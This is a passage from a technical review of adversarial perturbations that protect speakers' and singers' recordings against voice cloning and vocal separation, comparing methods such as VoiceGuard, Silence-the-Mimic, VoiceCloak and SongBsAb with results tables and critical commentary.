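With VoiceGuard on AdaIN-VC, a speaker classifier attributed 99% of the protected recordings to the right person, but only 13% of the conversions. With Huang and colleagues' older embedding attack, the figures were 76% and 20%. The main improvement was in the protected recordings, because the older attack had altered about a quarter of them so much that the classifier attributed them to somebody else. Li and colleagues counted a success only if the protected recording kept the speaker's identity and the conversion lost it. By that rule, VoiceGuard succeeded in 86% of cases and the embedding attack in 57%. On a second converter, VQMIVC, the rates were 94% and 78%.

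Under a stricter rule, the protected recording also had to keep its words and an acceptable predicted quality. VoiceGuard then succeeded in 80% of cases with the masking penalty and 76% without it, compared with 33% for the spectrogram-based embedding attack. Most of the gain therefore came from altering the waveform instead of the spectrogram. Masking mainly improved the sound, raising the predicted quality of the protected recordings from 3.71 to 4.07 out of 5. It did little to weaken the protection, unlike in Schönherr and colleagues' attacks on speech recognition, perhaps because any other voice will do for protection, while their attack had to produce an exact phrase.

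### A trained generator and a reversible perturbation

All these optimisation methods start afresh for each recording. *Mimic Blocker* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead trains a network once, for about 25 hours, to add suitable noise to any recording in less than a second. The earlier method VSMask also uses a network to predict perturbations so that it can protect speech in real time.

Mimic Blocker's other innovation is to use WavLM or HuBERT, two public networks that compute general representations of speech, in its loss instead of a converter's own speaker encoder. The generator is trained to move the altered recording's representation away from the original's, without using a target speaker. Two other loss terms keep the waveform close to the original and make it hard for a second network to tell the two recordings apart.

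With Yu and colleagues' method, 88% of FreeVC's conversions no longer passed as the speaker, against 53% with Huang and colleagues' method. The protected recordings scored 3.63 on PESQ, a measure of speech quality that runs from about 1 to 4.5, against 1.61 for Huang and colleagues'. Six listeners judged 50 sets of clips. More than 99% of their votes attributed the protected recording to the right speaker, and 91% confidently assigned the conversion to someone else. These results call for some caution. Yu and colleagues took the figures for competing methods from an earlier paper, and the WavLM and HuBERT versions of their own method have the same PESQ and STOI scores to three decimal places, which is odd for generators trained against different networks.

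Protection can also get in the way of the speaker's own plans, such as licensing the voice for a dubbed film. Shu, Zheng and Chen, in *Recoverable Audio Adversarial Examples for Voice Protection in One-shot Voice Conversion* (2025), propose a perturbation that authorised users can undo. They protect a recording with any of the three losses, using squared distance and λ = 0.5. (With these settings the ideal embedding is no longer S(y) but a point as far beyond it as S(y) is from S(x).) The authorised user then computes a second perturbation δ′ and subtracts it. For the embedding version, the user solves

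minimise −λ · d(S(x + δ − δ′), S(y)),

which moves the recording away from the voice that the protection had pulled it towards. If δ′ equals δ, the original comes back exactly. But the loss doesn't ask for that. It rewards any embedding far from S(y), and the original is only one of many.

With the embedding attack on AdaIN-VC, a verifier accepted 80% of the conversions made from unprotected recordings, 37% after protection and only 41% after recovery. Recovery worked better with the end-to-end attack, where the rates were 81%, 40% and 60%. On FreeVC, which neither protection nor recovery had used, the acceptance rate with the embedding attack fell from 91% to 16% after protection and rose to 72% after recovery. A speaker who keeps the original file, or sends δ to the authorised users, gets a perfect recovery without the recovery step.

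The verifier's results and the listeners' judgements also differed here. With end-to-end protection on FreeVC, the verifier accepted 74% of the conversions, while listeners judged the speaker to be the same in only 7.8% of their answers. The listening test covered just ten speakers, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

### Silence-the-Mimic

VoiceGuard spends much of its time finding a balance between protection and sound quality. AntiFake, another widely used method, also balances the two with a weight in its loss. Silence-the-Mimic, which Xu published in October 2026, replaces the balancing with a fixed limit. It works as follows:

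1. It cuts the recording into overlapping windows of 512 samples and computes a spectrogram. It will change only the magnitudes, on a logarithmic scale, and keep the original phase.
2. It computes the masking threshold for every cell of the spectrogram. Cells above their threshold count as audible and the others as inaudible.
3. It sets a permitted range for each cell. An audible cell may move by 0.15 in either direction on the log scale. An inaudible one may take any value up to the masking threshold.
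4. It chooses a real person as the target from a bank of 100 speakers, taking the one whose embedding is fifth-furthest from the protector's.
5. It turns the altered spectrogram back into a waveform, computes that waveform's speaker embedding and adjusts the spectrogram to bring the embedding closer to the target. For some models, an additional term discourages abrupt changes over time.
6. It clamps every cell that has left its permitted range back to the nearest allowed value.

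The method repeats steps 5 and 6 for 80 iterations and then writes out the protected file. The limit is slightly loose, because a new spectrogram of that file can have some cells outside their range. This happens because the windows overlap, so the altered magnitudes combined with the old phase usually don't match any real waveform exactly.

Xu tested the method on 500 VCTK recordings by 100 speakers, with white-box access to the speaker encoders of four cloning models. The models were three voice converters (FreeVC, QuickVC and TriAAN-VC) and a text-to-speech system (GPT-SoVITS). The table shows how many clones the verifier ECAPA-TDNN rejected, the PESQ score of the protected recordings and the computing time per recording. AntiFake ran for its official 1,000 iterations.

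| Cloning model | Protection | Clones rejected | PESQ | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-SoVITS | Silence-the-Mimic | 95.4% | 2.54 | 1.0 |
| | AntiFake | 72.6% | 2.00 | 38.3 |
| | VoiceGuard | 95.2% | 1.72 | 30.9 |
| FreeVC | Silence-the-Mimic | 98.8% | 2.86 | 2.0 |
| | AntiFake | 77.2% | 2.04 | 43.4 |
| | VoiceGuard | 84.4% | 1.79 | 56.8 |
| QuickVC | Silence-the-Mimic | 99.6% | 2.59 | 1.8 |
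| | AntiFake | 51.2% | 2.58 | 42.6 |
| | VoiceGuard | 97.8% | 1.73 | 79.7 |
| TriAAN-VC | Silence-the-Mimic | 65.6% | 2.36 | 4.0 |
| | AntiFake | 67.2% | 2.03 | 57.5 |
| | VoiceGuard | 67.6% | 1.97 | 156.3 |

Silence-the-Mimic's largest speed-up was 45.3 times, over VoiceGuard on QuickVC, and came entirely from needing fewer steps. VoiceGuard ran 4,500 steps at about 18 milliseconds each, while Silence-the-Mimic ran 80 at about 22 milliseconds. When AntiFake also ran for only 80 iterations, Silence-the-Mimic was 1.59 times as fast on average. AntiFake protected better in that short run than with 1,000 iterations, with rejection rates of 88% to 92% on the first three models, but the recordings sounded worse. Silence-the-Mimic's main advance is that it provides both strong protection and decent sound in 80 steps.

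The rejection rate depends on the verifier. On GPT-SoVITS, a different verifier, Pyannote, rejected 69% of the clones with Silence-the-Mimic and 81% with VoiceGuard. A high rejection rate also means little if the model clones badly even without protection. But FreeVC clones well. When Xu set AntiFake's quality weight so high that it added very little noise, ECAPA-TDNN rejected only 3% of the clones, so the 98.8% rejection rate is due to the protection.

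Without a real person as the target, the rejection rate on FreeVC was about the same, but the predicted quality of the protected recordings fell from 3.80 to 3.38. A neural network predicted these scores, so they are not direct evidence that listeners would barely hear the changes, which is the method's claimed advantage.

TriAAN-VC resisted all three methods at these settings. Its speaker encoder produces an embedding whose length varies with the recording. AntiFake could raise the rejection rate on TriAAN-VC to 99.8%, but PESQ then fell to 1.07, close to the bottom of the scale. Yu and colleagues, however, report 99% success on the same converter with a PESQ of 3.63. They used a different verification threshold and different recordings, and the results are so far apart that deciding which method is better would take a joint test that includes unprotected clones.

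### Converters without a single speaker embedding

#### Diffusion models

A diffusion-based converter starts from noise and removes it over many steps until speech remains. At each step, the network estimates the direction towards natural speech, called the score. It uses the reference recording through attention, which weights parts of the recording by their relevance to the sound being generated.

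Hu and colleagues argue that this defeats the older methods because the gradient can vanish as it passes back through dozens of steps, and because no single component carries the voice. VoiceCloak therefore combines four losses. The first moves the recording's WavLM embedding away from the speaker and towards the average of speakers of the opposite gender. The second changes which parts of the reference the attention draws on. The other two are meant to ruin the sound. One inflates the score so that the steps overshoot, and the other pushes the network's internal features towards those it produces for pure noise.

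The comparison on the converter DiffVC includes Huang and colleagues' method, VoiceGuard, and the attack from *Adversarial speech for voice privacy protection from Personalized Speech generation* (2024), which targets only a speaker encoder.

| Added to the reference recording | Conversions accepted as the speaker | Predicted quality of the conversions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5% | 3.96 |
| Random noise | 55.2% | 3.72 |
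| Huang and colleagues' perturbation | 36.2% | 3.57 |
| Speaker encoder attack | 20.8% | 3.60 |
| VoiceGuard | 16.5% | 3.63 |
| VoiceCloak | 11.4% | 2.36 |

These figures don't support the claim that earlier methods are largely ineffective against diffusion models. The verifier accepted only one in six conversions of recordings protected by VoiceGuard, though VoiceGuard's noise was much louder than VoiceCloak's. The speaker encoder attack cut acceptance by almost three quarters with noise about as quiet as VoiceCloak's.

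When Hu and colleagues tested their losses separately, the embedding loss alone reduced acceptance to 8.6%, lower than the full method did. The predicted quality stayed at 3.57, so the converted speech was clear but sounded like somebody else. This usually doesn't count as success under Hu and colleagues' definition, which requires the conversion both to fail verification and to sound bad. VoiceCloak meets that definition in 71% of cases and VoiceGuard in 43%. But the embedding loss alone still works for a speaker who only wants to avoid impersonation, and it is simpler than VoiceCloak, which takes about 149 seconds per recording.

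#### Token-based models

Many recent cloning systems convert speech into tokens, which are entries from a fixed codebook, and use a language model to continue the sequence. Some have no speaker encoder. *E2E-VGuard* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists three text-to-speech models, VALL-E X, E2-TTS and F5-TTS, that copy the voice from a reference recording supplied as context.

The tokeniser assigns each stretch of sound to the nearest codebook entry, so a small change to the sound usually leaves the token unchanged, and the gradient is zero and cannot guide the attack. The solution is to attack the continuous numbers that the tokeniser computes just before it looks up the entry. If they change enough, the token changes too. E2E-VGuard targets the tokens indirectly, by lowering the similarity between the original and the protected recording in five neural encoders at once and in a classic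 set of hand-designed frequency features. This should disturb the tokens whichever tokeniser is used.

*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes a perturbation that changed 99.9% of the tokens from the tokeniser of CosyVoice, a cloning system. Gaussian noise of the same energy changed 56%, yet a speech recogniser based on HuBERT got fewer than 10% of the words wrong with such noise. Tokens can therefore change without the speech changing, so the number of changed tokens is weak evidence of protection on its own. The attack also targeted the words, not the voice.

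*RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested several protective perturbations on 18 open text-to-speech cloning models, including token-based, diffusion-based and mixed designs. The strongest, SafeSpeech and its variant SPEC, made the clones less similar to the speaker on most of the models. Some models, such as Spark-TTS, also did badly with ordinary noise, so part of the drop in similarity may reflect their fragility more than the protection. SafeSpeech was designed to disrupt the training of cloning models and doesn't target a speaker embedding, so the results show that modern cloning systems remain vulnerable, but not that attacking the embedding is the best way to exploit this.

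The embedding method needs a network whose representation of a voice changes along with what the converter picks up, but the converter itself doesn't have to store the voice as a single vector. WavLM worked well as that network for DiffVC. The evidence that any such substitute works is weaker for models that treat the reference recording as context.

### Compared with attacks on speaker verification

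Altering a recording to prevent voice conversion can involve the same calculation as attacking a speaker verification system. YourTTS, a cloning system that also does voice conversion, uses a verification network as its speaker encoder. *Adversarial speech for voice privacy protection from Personalized Speech generation* describes an attack on YourTTS with 50 signed gradient steps, a type of attack also used against verification. The added noise was 37 dB below the speech. The embeddings of the original and altered recordings had a cosine similarity of −0.06, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

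An attack on verification only has to change the embedding, but in voice conversion the changed embedding must also pass through a decoder and a vocoder and produce a different voice, in words the protector has never heard. The change may not survive these steps. Li and colleagues cite experiments on image generators in which an altered input fooled a classifier, but the generator didn't reconstruct the attacker's chosen class. With YourTTS, the change did survive. When a separate verifier compared real recordings with conversions, its equal error rate rose from about 10% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

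The two attacks also have opposite aims for speaker verification. An attacker of verification succeeds when the verifier misjudges the altered recording, whereas a protector wants friends, other listeners and voice logins to keep recognising the speaker while the converter's encoder fails to. The protector also wants the perturbation to work on every converter that a cloner might use, but a perturbation that misled all speaker encoders would also mislead the ones in voice logins.

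Protectors must also reckon with cloners who clean the file first, and *De-AntiFake* (2025) found existing protections vulnerable to this.

Finally, an attack on a verifier ends with one decision, while a cloner may produce many recordings that others can compare. In the YourTTS experiment, the perturbations moved all of a speaker's recordings away from the true voice without spreading them far apart, so the clones no longer matched the speaker but still tended to resemble each other. When the verifier compared conversions made from different protected recordings, its error rate was about 29%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

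## Protecting both inputs of singing voice conversion

Altering the reference recording protects a speaker because a cloner of speech usually wants only the voice. A cloner of songs may also want the words and melody. One may use a song as the reference recording, to make the singer's voice perform other songs, and another may use it as the content recording, to hear it in a different voice. "AI Sun Yanzi", an imitation of the Mandopop star Stefanie Sun, has covered more than 1,000 songs by other artists. Sun's recordings supplied the voice, and the other artists' recordings supplied everything else. The owner of a song releases one file without knowing how it will be used, so the protection has to work for both uses.

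*SongBsAb* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed the first method that protects both inputs of singing voice conversion. Attacks on the content recording are rare, and the survey by Song and colleagues lists only one besides SongBsAb. *Challenges in Protection against Deepfakes in Speech* (Pal, Juvela and colleagues, 2026) compares ten protective methods for speech. All ten target the speaker's identity, and only E2E-VGuard is also designed to make the words unintelligible.

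### The three encoders of a singing converter

A singing converter usually has three encoders, one more than a speech converter. The identity encoder is a speaker encoder. Cloners often supply several reference recordings, and the converter averages their embeddings. The lyric encoder extracts the words from the content recording, and the pitch encoder extracts the melody. The decoder combines the three encoders' outputs.

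Chen and colleagues tested five converters. Lora-SVC, Vits-SVC and Grad-SVC use a speaker verification network for the voice and Whisper, HuBERT or both for the words. NeuCo-SVC uses WavLM-Large for both voice and words. These four can imitate a new singer from a few recordings, while the fifth, StarGANv2-SVC, needs further training for each singer.

### The losses

#### Identity

Let x be the original vocal and x′ the protected one, with S as the identity encoder. The identity loss is

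L_id = cos(S(x′), S(x)) − λ · cos(S(x′), s*),

where cos is cosine similarity and s* describes another singer's voice. Minimising the first term pushes the embedding away from the real singer, and minimising the second pulls it towards s*.

To choose s*, the method averages the embeddings of several recordings by each singer of the opposite gender in a public collection, then takes the average least similar to the protected singer's. It uses the opposite gender because listeners notice a change of gender more easily than a change between two similar voices. Huang and colleagues also used a speaker of the opposite gender, but picked one at random and used a single recording of that person. In Chen and colleagues' comparisons, choosing the least similar singer and averaging several recordings both made the protection stronger. During the search, the similarity to the real singer fell from 1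 to −0.28 on average, while the similarity to s* rose from −0.05 to 0.98.

#### Lyrics

With C as the lyric encoder and z₁ to z_K as recordings with other words, the lyric loss has two parts:

L_high = (1/K) · Σ [1 − cos(C(x′), C(z_k))]

L_low = (1/K) · Σ [1 − cos(A(x′), A(z_k))].

A stands for the simpler acoustic features that the encoder uses to identify the words, such as the energy in each frequency band or the output of HuBERT's first layers. Disturbing both levels garbled the words more than disturbing either one alone.

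Chen and colleagues used ten recordings (K = 10) because some are harder to imitate than others. With cosine similarity, averaging over ten targets has the same minimum as using a single target that points in their average direction. The loss therefore moves the vocal towards a blend of the ten texts rather than any one of them. Judging by the reported loss values, the average similarity to the ten recordings rose only from 0.47 to 0.67, far short of the 0.98 for identity. This is enough for the owner, who needs the lyrics to be wrong but doesn't need them to match a particular text.

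#### Masking by the backing track

Listeners normally hear a vocal together with instruments, which can also hide noise. The masking loss is the same penalty that Qin and colleagues used, but the threshold is now the higher of two:

θ = max(θ_voice, θ_backing). If the voice could hide noise of up to 20 dB in some cell of the spectrogram and the guitars could hide 45 dB, the method allows 45 dB. Taking the maximum is a simplification, since Chen and colleagues did not model how the ear combines sounds from two channels.

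#### Balancing the losses

The full method minimises these losses together with two more that help the perturbation transfer to unknown encoders. The losses have very different scales, so fixed weights would need a lot of tuning. SongBsAb instead normalises each loss at every step:

L̃ = (L − μ) / √v,

where μ and v are the mean and variance of that loss over the steps so far. Subtracting μ doesn't affect the gradient. Dividing by √v scales down the gradient of a loss that has varied widely, so that no single loss dominates the sum. The owner can also switch off the identity or the lyric loss to protect only one kind of use.

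This balancing makes inaudibility one goal among several. The masking loss jumps early in the search because a loud perturbation is the quickest way to reduce the other losses. It then falls, but to an average of 0.056 instead of zero, so a little of the noise stays above the threshold. In Silence-the-Mimic, Xu prevents this trade-off by clamping every cell to a permitted range. SongBsAb runs for 1,000 steps, which took 287 seconds per vocal on an older graphics card.

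### White-box results

Chen and colleagues used a Chinese collection with 76 singers and an English one with 12. From each, they took the 2,000 singer-song pairs whose unprotected conversions were most similar to the singer, as measured by a separate verification network. They protected both inputs with full knowledge of the identity and lyric encoders. A conversion counted as successful if its similarity to the singer was at least 0.41 and its word error rate was no higher than the average for unprotected conversions.

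The table shows the results for the four converters that need only a few recordings. The last three columns show the fall in successful imitations of the voice, regardless of the words. AttackVC is the name used in later papers for Huang and colleagues' method, and AttackVC-W is Chen and colleagues' adaptation of it, which alters the waveform directly.

| Converter and language | Similarity to the singer | Lyric word error rate | SongBsAb | AntiFake | AttackVC-W |
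|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lora-SVC, Chinese | 0.54 → 0.05 | 13.9% → 76.1% | 88.1% | 65.5% | 41.4% |
| Vits-SVC, Chinese | 0.51 → 0.09 | 14.9% → 90.4% | 82.6% | 71.1% | 40.1% |
| Grad-SVC, Chinese | 0.48 → 0.11 | 32.1% → 103.6% | 85.2% | 77.8% | 59.2% |
| NeuCo-SVC, Chinese | 0.65 → 0.22 | 18.1% → 86.5% | 88.8% | 70.7% | 78.5% |
| Lora-SVC, English | 0.47 → 0.12 | 23.3% → 79.9% | 87.7% | 70.8% | 79.2% |
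| Vits-SVC, English | 0.48 → 0.12 | 18.4% → 78.4% | 80.1% | 75.8% | 69.1% |
| Grad-SVC, English | 0.45 → 0.16 | 41.1% → 94.5% | 83.4% | 74.8% | 69.7% |
| NeuCo-SVC, English | 0.59 → 0.16 | 22.6% → 76.6% | 86.9% | 79.0% | 81.9% |

SongBsAb reduced conversion success by 97.3% to 99.4% when success required both the right voice and the right words. The reduction is so large partly because it combines the effects of two protections. For Lora-SVC on Chinese songs, about 12% of the imitations survived the identity attack and about 8% of the lyrics survived the lyric attack. If the two are independent, both survive in only about 1% of cases. A cloner who puts a protected singer's voice on an unprotected song faces only the identity attack, so the 80% to 89% figures in the table apply to that singer. When Chen and colleagues protected one input at a time, each protection worked about as well as before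 but did not protect the other input.

SongBsAb beat the better of the two older methods by 4 to 23 percentage points on identity alone. Neither older method was designed to disturb the lyrics, and lyric error rates stayed about the same with both. The original AttackVC, which alters a spectrogram and then rebuilds the waveform, reduced successful imitations by only 0.1% in its only test, on Lora-SVC. It distorted the recording much more than SongBsAb did, which suggests that general damage to the sound doesn't explain SongBsAb's results. With StarGANv2-SVC, tested only in English, SongBsAb prevented nearly all conversions by every measure.

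SongBsAb's protected songs also sounded better, with PESQ scores of at least 3.7, while AntiFake mostly scored around 3 and AttackVC-W never above 1.7. But Chen and colleagues measured PESQ with the backing track mixed in, and only SongBsAb was designed to hide noise under it. Neither collection includes backing tracks, so they used the same recording of "Amazing Grace" as the backing track for every song. A dense rock arrangement would probably hide more noise, and a sparse piano part less.

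#### What listeners heard

Chen and colleagues recruited 120 people in China for each of three listening tasks. In the first task, listeners attributed conversions from protected recordings to a different singer in 97% of their answers. The figure was 39% for unprotected recordings, so conversion was far from perfect even without protection. Listeners recognised the singer in the protected recordings themselves in more than 93% of answers. The results were similar with English songs and listeners in the United States.

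The protection of the lyrics was less convincing. Just over 71% of answers described the words of a protected conversion as unclear, different or partly different, against 7% without protection. Up to 29% of answers therefore reported no damage to the words, although more than 90% of the lyric conversions had failed by the automatic measure. A "partly different" lyric may still be recognisable as the original. Each of these two tasks included only five protected conversions made with known encoders, and the large number of listeners doesn't make up for so few songs.

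In the third task, people said whether a complete song contained noise and whether it spoiled their enjoyment. They called protected songs "clean" less often than normal ones, but a large majority said the noise didn't bother them. "Tolerable" therefore describes the perturbation better than "inaudible".

### The lyric attack compared with an attack on speech recognition

Whisper and HuBERT are the basis of many speech recognisers, so SongBsAb's lyric loss attacks some of the same features as an attack on transcription. A slight change in these features may leave a recogniser's transcript intact, because the recogniser has a decision boundary, whereas a singing converter passes the features to a decoder that produces sound, so a slightly wrong vowel in the features is also slightly wrong in the output.

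This makes it easier to do some damage but harder to be sure that the damage is enough. Carlini and Wagner could read the transcript and see whether it matched their phrase. Chen and colleagues had to run the conversion and transcribe the result with another recogniser, Conformer. Some of Conformer's errors come from the strange sound of the converted voice rather than from changed words, which may be why the automatic scores look better for the owner than the listeners' answers do.

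The pitch encoder also still extracts the right notes, so the decoder outputs the garbled syllables to the original tune. A listener who knows the song could fill in many of the words, which a recogniser can't do.

### When the cloner extracts the vocals first

Chen and colleagues assume that cloners download songs and "easily" extract the singing, but they didn't run a source separator in any of their tests. They treated the voice and the backing track as separate channels, so the converters received the protected vocal exactly as SongBsAb had produced it. In a released song, the two are normally mixed together.

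In practice, according to *YingMusic-SVC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a separator splits the song into lead vocal, backing vocals and instruments. The converter processes only the lead vocal, and the instruments are then added back. The perturbation must therefore survive the separator to reach any of the encoders it was computed for.

The masking loss may make this harder. SongBsAb allows the loudest noise in cells where the instruments are loud, and a mask-based separator turns those cells down when it extracts the vocals. In the earlier example with 45 dB of noise under the guitars, a mask weight of 0.1 would reduce that noise by 20 dB. Noise hidden under the voice should survive better. This prediction still needs to be tested, since a separator that generates its output directly could behave differently.

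The backing track no longer masks any noise that survives separation. A protected vocal had a PESQ score of 2.1 on its own and over 4.0 with the backing track. A cloner may therefore hear that something is wrong with the extracted vocal, although they could confuse the noise with artefacts left by the separator.

#### What later work has tested

No one appears to have published a test that mixes a protected vocal into a song, separates it again and then converts it. Pal and colleagues' table of ten protective methods for speech does not include music separation among the transformations tested. The closest test is by Jin and colleagues, who cleaned protected speech with Demucs, from the same family as the music separator HTDemucs, and then measured how well cloning models could copy the speaker from it. But they used Demucs to remove noise from speech, not to extract a singer from a band.

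A newer method for songs leaves the same gap. *My Music My Choice* (2025) describes a network that alters a vocal to make the converter's output unintelligible. Umur Aybars Ciftci of Binghamton University led the work with the company Cauth AI. The protected vocals scored 0.944 on STOI, and the clones made from them scored 0.558. ScienceBlog's *A New Tool Hides Singers’ Voices from the AI Systems* gives 0.912 and 0.420 for a test on 150 songs. STOI measures intelligibility, so both sets of scores are weak evidence of whether a clone still sounds like the singer. They fit the scenario in Binghamton University's *Deepfake songs are exploding. This tool shuts them down* (2026), where other voices perform a new Bad Bunny song, which makes the song the content recording.

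According to *My Music My Choice*, the protection still works when the vocals are mixed back into full songs. The abstract doesn't mention separating the vocals from the mix again, which is the step that matters to someone cloning the voice. ScienceBlog reports that the team left resistance to deliberate removal of the protection for future work.

#### Other obstacles in a real pipeline

A test that includes source separation needs unprotected songs as a control, because separation alone damages the words. *YingMusic-SVC* reports that when Seed-VC converted clean lead vocals, the character error rate of the converted lyrics was 10.89%, compared with 18.64% for unperturbed vocals extracted by the paper's own separator. The similarity to the chosen singer hardly changed (0.801 and 0.800). Without the control, a tester could attribute errors caused by the separator to the lyric protection.

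Developers are also training converters to cope with imperfect vocals. *R2-SVC* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds simulated separation artefacts, such as echo and reverberation, to the training data and randomly alters the pitch. It is unknown whether such training also makes a converter less sensitive to adversarial perturbations.

YingMusic-SVC poses a further problem for lyric protection. Before extracting the words, it uses RVC, a popular voice converter, to change the content recording into a random singer's voice. This removes traces of the original singer, but it also regenerates the audio, so the perturbation may never reach the second lyric encoder. The perturbation therefore has to make RVC garble the words.

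Chen and colleagues did not test RVC or So-VITS-SVC, two of the most widely used singing converters. Both learn a singer's voice by training on that singer's recordings, so an attack designed to shift a reference embedding may not work on them. The lyric attack is more likely to work, since So-VITS-SVC extracts the lyrics with HuBERT and RVC builds on the same design.

A convincing test would mix the protected vocals with their real backing tracks, extract them with several separators, and convert them with the systems that cloners use. An owner could also include a separator in the search for the perturbation and compute the losses on the extracted vocal. Chen and colleagues suggest including known transformations such as compression in the search, but they didn't try it with a separator.

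### The melody and earlier releases

SongBsAb doesn't protect the melody directly. Chen and colleagues tried to do so by making the pitch features of the protected vocal as different as possible from the original's, but listeners noticed a different tune. A pitch track is a single curve that closely follows what people hear, so there is little room to change it without audibly changing the melody. The team hopes that garbled lyrics will discourage people from publishing covers, but a cloner who wants the tune can sing the song again with the right words and use that as the content recording. SongBsAb then protects only the voice, and only if the cloner uses a protected reference recording.

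Songs released before the owner began using the method are a bigger problem. For identity, a few protected recordings among older ones still have some effect, because the converter averages the embeddings. When one recording in ten was protected, successful imitations fell by at least 32%. But this result applies only if the cloner mixes old and new songs. Someone who knows about the protection can use only the old ones, and a well-known singer has usually released plenty. Chen and colleagues advise owners to replace old songs with protected versions on every platform they control, but this doesn't protect the copies that people have already downloaded.

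## Disrupting the separation of music into vocals and instruments

Someone who wants to clone a singer's voice usually has to extract the vocals from a finished song first. A musician could try to make that step fail, which would also hinder people who want to sample the vocals or make a karaoke version. In 2020, Takahashi and colleagues showed that adding barely audible noise to a song can do this, at least if the musician has the separator's weights. Their results are partly dated, because they attacked separators from around 2019 and today's models are much better at separating music.

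### The attack step by step

Let f(x) be the vocal track that the separator extracts from the song x. The attack looks for the noise δ that minimises

L(δ) = −‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² + λ · C(δ).

The first term rewards noise that changes the extracted vocals, and C is a penalty for noise that people could hear. The attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Separate the original song once and keep the vocals f(x) as the reference.
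2. Add faint random noise to the song.
3. Separate the altered song and compute L.
4. Compute the gradient of L for every sample of the noise and adjust the noise to lower L.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until they have run 300 times.

A larger λ gives quieter noise.

The search needs the random noise in step 2 because, as explained earlier, the gradient is zero at the unaltered song. Apart from the minus sign, the gradient of the first term is

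2Jᵀ(f(x + δ) − f(x)),

where the matrix J lists how strongly each output sample responds to each input sample. The bracket is zero at δ = 0, however sensitive the separator may be. Someone who wants a speech recogniser to output a particular phrase doesn't have this problem, because the original transcript differs from that phrase and the loss has a slope from the start.

For a small δ, the output changes by about Jδ, so the gradient is about 2JᵀJδ. Each step therefore enlarges the parts of the noise to which the separator responds most, so a search that begins with random noise finds the patterns that do the most damage. If each step enlarges one component by 5% and another by 1%, then after 100 steps the first has grown about 130-fold and the second less than threefold.

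The starting noise must not be too faint, either. The damage grows with the square of the noise amplitude, while the penalty grows in direct proportion to it. Below a certain amplitude, the penalty outweighs the damage, and the search shrinks the noise to zero.

Takahashi and colleagues don't say where their search for the noise started. Their formula for the fast gradient sign method takes the gradient at the unaltered song, and following it literally would produce no noise. They still measured some damage with this method, so their program presumably started elsewhere. *Amicable Examples for Informed Source Separation* (Takahashi and Mitsufuji, 2021), a follow-up by two of the three researchers on noise that improves separation, started from uniform random noise between −0.01 and 0.01. If the music has an average (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.1, this noise is about 25 dB below it, which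 is louder than the finished noise in either paper's main tests. A search that starts there has to make the noise quieter as well as more effective.

The formula also suggests that the fast gradient sign method was weak because it takes only one step, and so corrects the random start only once. Against the separator Open-Unmix, it lowered the SDR of the vocals by about 0.4 dB, and louder noise did not lower it further. With projected gradient descent and ordinary gradient descent, the damage grew with the noise level. Ordinary gradient descent did more damage at every level, possibly because it can change some samples much more than others, whereas a signed step changes them all by the same amount. Takahashi and colleagues used ordinary gradient descent for all their other tests.

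### Noise that follows the loudness of the music

The penalty C divides the song into short windows and adds up the relative loudness of the noise in each:

C(δ) = Σₙ ‖δₙ‖ / ‖xₙ‖,

where δₙ and xₙ are the noise and the music in window n. Takahashi and colleagues call this the short-term power ratio, although the formula divides amplitudes. In the follow-up, a window had 4,096 samples, or 93 milliseconds.

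If a quiet bar has a hundredth of the chorus's amplitude, the search penalises the same noise 100 times as heavily there. It therefore puts most of the noise into the loud passages. In one example, the noise was absent during the silence at the start of the song and grew as the music got louder.

This is simpler than the masking thresholds that other attacks use and adds little computation to the search, but it ignores frequency. It treats a high-pitched hiss over a loud bass note as well hidden, though a listener might hear the hiss clearly.

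Eleven people tested the method by listening to nine six-second clips for each type of limit and trying to tell the original from the altered version. They were right just over half the time with the power ratio and about three quarters of the time with a plain Euclidean norm. The two kinds of noise did almost the same damage (5.23 and 5.25 dB). But the noise made with the plain norm had about 40% more power, so its uneven placement may not be the only reason people heard it.

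The score for the power ratio is close to chance, but it comes from only 99 answers, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 43% to 62%. At the upper end, listeners would have heard the noise in almost a quarter of the trials and guessed in the rest. In the follow-up, which provides better evidence, Takahashi and Mitsufuji asked 40 audio engineers, who were right 51% and 49% of the time, to judge five songs at each of two noise levels. The louder noise was 27.8 dB below the music, compared with about 30 dB in the first test. However, this noise was designed to help the separator and might sound different from noise designed to disrupt it.

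### Three measures of success

A test of such an attack has to show that the separation got worse, that the song hardly changed, and that the noise itself didn't cause the loss of quality. Takahashi and colleagues used a measure for each. With y as the true vocals, they are:

- **Damage to the separation:** SDR(y, f(x)) − SDR(y, f(x + δ)). This is the number of decibels that the extracted vocals lose when the attacker alters the song.
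- **Change to the input:** SDR(x, x + δ). A high value means that the altered song is close to the original.
- **Damage from simply adding the noise:** SDR(y, f(x)) − SDR(y, f(x) + δ). Here the separator processes the clean song, and the tester adds the noise to its output.

The scores are medians, taken within each song and then over all songs, as is usual in this field. A few seconds of ruined vocals hardly affect a median, so these scores barely reflect brief failures. A brief failure isn't enough to protect a song anyway, since a voice cloner can use the rest of the vocals, but it could matter more for automatic lyric transcription.

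### White-box results on MUSDB18

MUSDB18 is a standard collection of 150 songs with separate recordings of the vocals, drums, bass and everything else. Takahashi and colleagues used its 50 test songs to attack the vocal separation of two open models, Open-Unmix, which predicts masks for a spectrogram, and Demucs, which outputs waveforms directly. The added noise was about 37 dB below the music. The table shows how many decibels of SDR each output lost.

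| Output | Open-Unmix | Demucs |
|---|---|---|
| Vocals (attacked) | 2.66 | 5.83 |
| Other instruments | 0.67 | 3.19 |
| Drums | 0.14 | 1.30 |
| Bass | 0.06 | 0.09 |

Simply adding the noise to the output lowered quality by at most 0.04 dB. The noise lost most of its effect on a separator with a different architecture.

Demucs was clearly the more vulnerable of the two models. But they differ in their input, their layers and how they produce sound, so two results aren't enough to tell which difference made Demucs more vulnerable.

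For Open-Unmix, the team computed the noise both on the spectrogram and directly on the waveform. The spectrogram version did slightly more damage (2.66 against 2.50 dB) with slightly quieter noise, even though converting it to a waveform required an algorithm that estimates the missing phase. In voice protection, the same kind of conversion had made the early methods much less effective.

#### Why the other instruments suffer unequally

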